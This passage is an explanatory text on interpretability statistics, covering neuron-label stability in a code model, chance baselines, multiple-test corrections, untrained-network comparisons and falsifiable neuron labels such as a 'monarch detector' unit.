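The two draws agreed closely, with a median cosine of 0.986 between their profiles, compared with about 0.71 in an untrained copy of the network. Typically, 56 prompts were enough to reproduce the profile from all 720 with a cosine of 0.99, so having too few inputs was not a serious problem for these constructs.

Changing the population had a larger effect. Because Wilam had recorded every choice, reweighting the prompts could imitate a different mix of code without running the model again. The profiles moved by a median of 2.34 noise units, and only four of the 188 stayed within one unit. The shift is large in these units partly because the noise unit is small. The median cosine between the original and reweighted profiles was still 0.91, so the profiles depend on the mix of prompts but remain similar when it changes.

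The choice of measuring unit also affected which neurons counted as a construct's carriers, which Wilam defines as the 5% of neurons with the largest entries. Measuring ordinary spread over broader kinds of position produced groups that shared between 73% and 87% of their neurons with the originals, depending on how broad the categories were. For most constructs, this changed the group more than drawing new prompts did. A list of carriers is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of ordinary spread used to produce it.

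Comparing the carriers of different constructs shows how much a label depends on which inputs count as having the property. For example, neither "the word for" nor "a loop" fully describes what the carriers for loops respond to. The word "for" begins a loop, but it can also appear in a comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list. The carriers for these two roles shared only about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 87% for two samples of loops and 5% for random groups. The carriers also differ among loops. The model uses different tokens for "for" depending on whether the line is indented, and the carriers for indented and unindented loops shared only about half their neurons.

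To test whether the model uses the carriers, Wilam set them to zero and measured the model's loss (its prediction error) at positions where the construct's grammar determines the next token. At the end of pretraining, zeroing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random groups of the same size, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right token by a further 0.67. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of 16 constructs, and largest for "try", at 5.95 nats.

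This is good evidence that the carriers matter as a group, but weak evidence about any one of them, since each group contains more than 7,000 neurons. The random groups had the same number of neurons as the carriers but weren't matched for activity. Many carriers serve several constructs, so removing them could damage the model's handling of code in general, and Wilam measured the loss only at the construct's own positions. A larger effect also doesn't necessarily mean a better choice of neurons. When Wilam ignored the kind of position and used one overall spread for each neuron, the selected neurons had a larger median effect (0.73 nats), which Wilam attributes to neurons that are highly active because of their position rather than the construct.

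Linear probes were much less informative. Wilam trained them to distinguish set A from set B, and their median accuracy was 0.998 at the first saved stage of the model's training and 0.999 at the end. Scores this close to the maximum can't show which constructs the model represents more strongly, or how this changes during training. The profiles kept changing over the same period. Early in training, they moved by a median of 8.56 noise units in 1,000 steps, so a list of carriers from one stage may not describe a later one.

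The noise unit is too small because both draws use the same eight basic code structures per construct and vary only the surroundings, such as names and neighbouring statements. The agreement of 0.986 therefore shows that the profile is stable across new surroundings, but not whether it would be stable across eight new structures. Wilam calculates confidence intervals by resampling the structures instead, but these were also noticeably too narrow for 33 constructs.

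Set B also failed to match set A for the eight constructs that can contain other statements, including "for", "if" and "while", so their profiles partly reflect those other statements. Correcting the mismatch moved the "for" profile by 2.95 noise units and the "with" profile by 5.50, but the data didn't allow a correction for the other six. The profiles of some of these constructs also changed when the prompt became longer.

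The method requires a researcher to name the property in advance, so it can't reveal that a neuron responds to something nobody thought of. Wilam tested it on one model and one programming language, with short generated prompts, and did not compare the results with real code. Python is convenient because software can determine exactly what role each token plays. Many properties of ordinary language have no exact definition, and it would be harder to build a set B that differs from set A only in the property.

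## Chance baselines and falsifiable labels

A search over many neurons will find good matches for a property even if no neuron is related to it. Wilam's language model for code has 147,456 neurons. If none of them were related to the property, a test at the 5% level would still pick out about 7,400.

### Searching many neurons

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 inputs through a model of that size and keeps the neuron whose activations correlate best with the property. The correlation of an unrelated neuron is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √1,000, or 0.032, so any one neuron will rarely reach 0.1. But the highest of 147,456 independent values typically lies about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The winner would therefore score about 0.14 by luck alone. With 100 inputs it would score about 0.43, and with 10,000 about 0.045. (Real neurons are not independent,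 which usually lowers these figures somewhat.)

Rare properties make this worse. Only about one of 1,000 inputs has neuron B's property. An unrelated neuron that is active on 50 of the 1,000 has a 5% chance of being active on that one, in which case its correlation with the property is 0.14. If every neuron in the model were this active, about 7,400 of them would tie for the highest correlation.

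One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each neuron. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 147,456, or about 0.0000003, which requires a correlation of about 0.16 on 1,000 inputs. The chance that any unrelated neuron passes is then at most 5%. Trying 1,000 labels on every neuron increases the number of tests to 147 million, but raises the required correlation only to about 0.20.

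Bonferroni is stricter than necessary for someone who wants a list of candidates and can tolerate a few mistakes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of mistakes on the list instead. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ number of tests

and keeps the first k neurons. If 1,000 neurons pass, about 50 of them at most should be there by chance.

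Neither correction fixes the top neuron's score, which is still too high on average because the neuron ranked first partly by luck. To get an unbiased estimate, the researcher has to choose the neuron on one dataset and score it on another. An unrelated neuron that scored 0.14 on the first dataset will average zero on the second, where it is the only neuron tested. The researcher must also choose the threshold and the label without using the second dataset.

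*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes using the same data to select a group and then to test it as circular analysis, or "double dipping". In its example, researchers find no overall change in firing rates after a manipulation. They then group the neurons by their activity beforehand, and the neurons that started low appear to have increased. Noise alone would produce the same pattern, because a low reading is partly due to chance and the next one tends to be closer to the average. Picking the neuron with the highest score and reporting that same score is the same mistake, with a high reading instead of a low one.

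### The dispute over number-selective units

A small test dataset can mislead for reasons other than chance. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise objects had developed units that respond to the number of dots in a picture. They tested 37,632 units on 336 images, with seven images for each combination of 16 numbers and three drawing styles. A unit counted as number-selective if its activation differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) but not between styles, and if the two factors did not interact. By this definition, 3,601 units (9.6%) were number-selective.

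Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. The share of units that passed fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. With the original number of images, the share was higher in an untrained network (12.8%) than in the trained one. They conclude that the units had passed because there were too few images for so many units.

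They are probably right that few of these units respond to number alone, but chance can't be the whole explanation. A test at the 1% level passes about 1% of unrelated units, or 376 here. That is far fewer than 3,601, and it would not shrink to zero as images were added. The more likely cause is the original definition's requirement that style have *no* significant effect, which treats a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none. If a unit responds to both the number of dots and their size, a small dataset may not reveal the effect of size, so the unit passes. With more images, the effect becomes significant and the unit fails.

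Units can pass the stricter test. When Zhang and Wu trained a network specifically to count dots, about 60% of its units still qualified with 100 images per combination.

### What each baseline rules out

A neuron's score means little until the researcher knows what score something uninteresting would get. Researchers use several baselines, which answer different objections:

| Baseline | A clearly better score rules out | Still possible |
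|---|---|---|
| The same neurons with shuffled property labels | Luck in this sample | The neuron responds to a correlated property |
| Random directions in the same layer | Any direction would do as well | The untrained network had the same neuron |
| Random neurons matched for layer, activity and outgoing weights | Any equally active neuron would do as well | The effect has nothing to do with the label |
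| The same architecture with random weights | The inputs and architecture produce the score without training | The network makes no use of the neuron |

The control tasks used with probes are a variant of the first row that also tests for memorising. BERT's neurons failed the comparison in the second row, because annotators found just as many patterns in random directions. Comparing against random directions also works for interventions. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the directions that carry one quantity, such as the number of dots, and measured the damage to a classifier for another quantity. They compared this with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

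A baseline has to go through the same search as the real neurons. If the researcher reports the best of 147,456 neurons, the fair comparison is with the best of 147,456 in each shuffle, not with the average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for turning such runs into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of baseline runs that score at least as high) ÷ (number of baseline runs + 1)

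With 20 runs the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099, so a convincing test doesn't need thousands of runs. The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, without a correction for multiple tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

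### Trained and random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the last baseline in the table to sparse autoencoder features. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of each model:

- One version had random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
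- Another kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised everything else.
- A third was the model as it stood before training began.
- As a control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word never looked the same twice.

A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. Heap and colleagues scored the labels by fuzzing, the test based on marked words. In the largest model, the ROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models.

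Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, but in the random versions it was generally lower and did not grow. Many features in the random versions responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which made them easy to label and gave them high scores. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels well, a difference that did not show up in the average score.

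Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder's features reflect learned computation. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

### Information without learning

An untrained network is not an empty one, since it can carry real information about its inputs. The feature in the random network that responds to "papers" really does respond to "papers", and its label may be a perfectly good description. Heap and colleagues give one reason why this happens. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active properties z, so that x = Dz for some matrix D. Multiplying by random weights W gives

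Wx = (WD)z

which is a mixture of the same few properties with different coefficients. An autoencoder may be able to recover them from either mixture.

A high score in an untrained network refutes the claim that a neuron's selectivity comes from learning, but it doesn't refute the claim that the neuron carries information about the property. Suppose the best neuron in a trained network has an ROC area of 0.93 for "dog", and the best neurons in 100 untrained copies score between 0.80 and 0.90. All of these networks have a neuron that carries information about dogs. The trained network's lead is significant (p = 0.0099), but only the lead is evidence of learning. If several untrained copies had also scored 0.93, the trained neuron would still be just as informative about dogs.

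*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 copies that have random weights. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The paper cautions that the other layers still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is available from the identity of each word and survives a pass through random layers. The sentiment result is also inconclusive, because the trained model's advantage grew in later layers and might be significant in a larger test.

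A third experiment separated the two contributions more clearly. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. Probes on the trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, which fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through layers with random weights. Probes on the trained final layers did significantly better than probes on the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings. But most of the raw score did not depend on what those layers had learned.

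### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A baseline can also use a trained model with an autoencoder that is only partly trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some weights were kept at or near their random starting values. One version froze the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. Another froze the decoder, which determines the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction change as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

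In their main results, from the language model Gemma 2, the baselines score about as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting a property from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others.

These baselines are less random than their name suggests. In the soft-frozen version, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its length, so training can still change it substantially. The causal-editing score of 0.73 must come from this version, because the fully frozen ones reached only about 0.63. Even when the decoder is frozen, the encoder is trained, so the network still learns when each feature should be active.

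The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels, since a label describes when a feature is active. Training clearly improved interpretability scores, with fully trained features averaging 0.90 on a test where guessing scores 0.5, while only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. But 30% is still a lot for features whose activation patterns are almost entirely random, and a researcher who showed only the best examples could make either autoencoder look impressive.

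The probing result is harder to dismiss. With a single feature, the frozen encoder scored 0.65, within 0.05 of the fully trained autoencoder at the same setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. Testing on a second dataset may not expose such a match, because if one of 73,728 random directions happens to separate sports news from business news, it may still do so on new articles. Only a comparison with other random directions would show that the match does not depend on training.

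Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although they explained 71% of the variance. They found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rest.

### Face-selective and number-selective units

Vision researchers disagree about whether untrained networks have units that respond selectively to faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 250 such units among the 43,264 in the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNets. The threshold was p < 0.001 without correction for multiple tests, so about 43 units would pass by chance even if none were selective for faces. The selected units also responded more to faces than to other objects in four new sets of face images,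 so chance selection can't explain the result.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, reached the opposite conclusion. They selected units using one set of images and tested them on another. All 36 trained networks had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, but none of the 20 untrained networks did by the same criterion. At a lower threshold, some untrained units qualified, but their selectivity did not replicate consistently on the second set.

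The thresholds account for much of the disagreement. Dipani and Ratan Murty required a t-statistic above 7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 7 in a trillion. A Bonferroni correction for 43,264 units would have required a p-value below about 1 in a million. Their threshold excludes units whose selectivity is real but weak. Together, the two studies suggest that random weights can produce weak selectivity for faces, but that strong selectivity requires training.

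How many units count as face-selective also depends on the measure. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four measures of face selectivity in a network trained to recognise faces and objects. An index that requires roughly twice as strong a response to faces classified up to 20% of individual units as face-selective, while the other three measures each classified at most 3%. None of the four agreed closely with a ranking of channels by the damage from removing each one. The index came closest, with an absolute correlation of only 0.29.

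Lado and Dobs also compared a trained network with the same network before training. From the middle layers onward, the four measures agreed with each other more in the trained network, and their agreement increased with depth only in that network. Training therefore changed something that a count of selective units could miss. But agreement doesn't show that the measures are right. Classifiers identified individual faces about equally well from the 96 channels each measure selected, and 96 random channels might have worked as well.

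For number selectivity, single units differ little between trained and untrained networks. In AlexNet, Cho and colleagues classified 7.7% of units as number-selective before training and 5.7% after, although the trained units were more sharply tuned. Classifiers that used all the units in the layer picked which of two pictures had more dots with 84.5% accuracy before training and 85.4% after.

The trained and untrained networks differed on a harder task, in which the classifier had to pick the picture with the higher *proportion* of white dots when that picture contained fewer white dots. The untrained network scored 49.9%, which is chance, and the trained one scored 60.6%. Training had moved the directions for number and proportion further apart in all 12 architectures that Cho and colleagues tested. Counting selective units alone would not have shown what training contributed.

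### Leavitt and Morcos's framework

Baselines are useful only if researchers have said what result would count against a label. Leavitt and Morcos's first recommendation in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* is to state a specific hypothesis that an experiment could show to be false. They also recommend quantifying findings and testing whether an explanation helps people predict what a network will do.

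They illustrate the first point by improving one hypothesis in stages:

1. *Very weak:* Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
2. *Weak:* If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons. This could be false, but such neurons might exist by chance or without being important.
3. *Average:* If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. This names an experiment and its expected result.
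4. *Strong:* Ablating neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on images with that feature, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a selective direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The last version is much better because it predicts for which images performance will drop and includes a rival explanation. Both experiments remove activity, so they test necessity. The version therefore doesn't quite separate necessity from sufficiency, although Leavitt and Morcos say it does. A test of sufficiency would need to switch the neuron or the direction on. The comparison also needs the matched baselines described above.

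### Rewriting "this neuron encodes monarch butterflies"

The AlexNet unit fc6.1199 looked like a monarch detector by precision, but it missed 95% of monarchs at the same threshold. The label "monarch detector" doesn't specify a threshold, and further figures from Gale and colleagues show how much the choice matters. The unit's activation is exactly zero on 596,734 of 721,536 photographs. If any activation above zero counts as a detection, the unit catches 94% of monarchs, but only about 1% of its detections are monarchs.

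Gale and colleagues suggest one reasonable standard for a detector: at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so recall and precision both exceed 0.5. Their reported scores aren't enough to determine whether fc6.1199 meets this standard at an intermediate threshold, so checking this would be a good test. The effect sizes for the ablation below are invented, and a researcher would have to set them before running the experiment.

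| | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Population** | The claim covers new photographs collected as ImageNet's were, of which about 0.1% show monarchs | Nothing by itself, but failure on drawings or video frames doesn't count |
| **Threshold** | One activation level, chosen on the original photographs, works on the new ones | The scores below hold only after someone adjusts the level |
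| **Score** | Precision and recall both exceed 0.5 | Either one is clearly below 0.5 |
| **Rival labels** | "Monarch" correlates with the unit better than "butterfly" or "orange-and-black wings" does | A rival correlates better |
| **Baseline** | The unit's correlation with "monarch" beats the best unit in each of 100 untrained AlexNets | Several untrained networks do as well, which refutes the claim that training produced the match |
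| **Ablation** | Setting the unit to zero lowers accuracy on monarchs by at least 2 points more than on other classes, and by more than ablating 95 of 100 matched units does | Other butterflies suffer as much, or matched units do as much damage |

The test is practical. A researcher could measure recall to within about 0.05 with 500 new photographs of monarchs. To estimate precision, they could run a large unlabelled collection through the network and have someone check 500 of the photographs that activate the neuron above the threshold.

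Rival labels should be tested on photographs chosen for that purpose, because a random sample will contain few images that distinguish between them. Viceroy butterflies would be especially useful because they are a different species with nearly the same wings as monarchs. If they activate the unit as strongly as monarchs do, "orange-and-black wings" is the better label. Gale and colleagues think that the unit responds to unknown features that are merely more common in monarchs.

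If ablation has no effect, the prediction fails, but the network might still use the unit alongside others that carry the same signal. The researcher could then set the unit to 39, its average activation on monarchs, while the network processes other pictures. If this raises the probability of "monarch" no more than the same change to matched units does, the case that the network uses the unit is much weaker.

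### Which claims each criterion can refute

"Encodes" can mean that a neuron carries information about a property, detects it, makes it readable or passes it on for use. An unfavourable result on one criterion doesn't refute all four claims:

| Criterion | Unfavourable result | Claim it refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Close to zero on a large dataset | Information, and therefore detection and readability from this neuron alone |
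| Activation frequency | No higher with the property than without it | Detection |
| Precision, recall and scores that combine them | Low at every threshold | Detection |
| Most-activating examples | Most of them lack the property | Detection by strong activation |
| Probing accuracy | No better than guessing on new inputs | Readability by that type of probe, from those neurons |
| Ablation and patching | The wrong inputs or outputs change | Use of the neuron for that property |

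Finding zero mutual information between a neuron and a property rules out the most, because the other claims about inputs all require some. A neuron can't detect a property it carries no information about. Carrying information isn't enough for detection, though, since neuron B does so and is still a poor detector. Zero information also doesn't rule out that the network uses the neuron, because a network can combine two neurons that are each uninformative alone, as in the exclusive-or example.

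If a neuron fails to beat shuffled labels on a small dataset of, say, 100 inputs, the researcher has no evidence for the label but may also have little evidence against it. To refute a claim that recall exceeds 0.5, for example, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 0.5.
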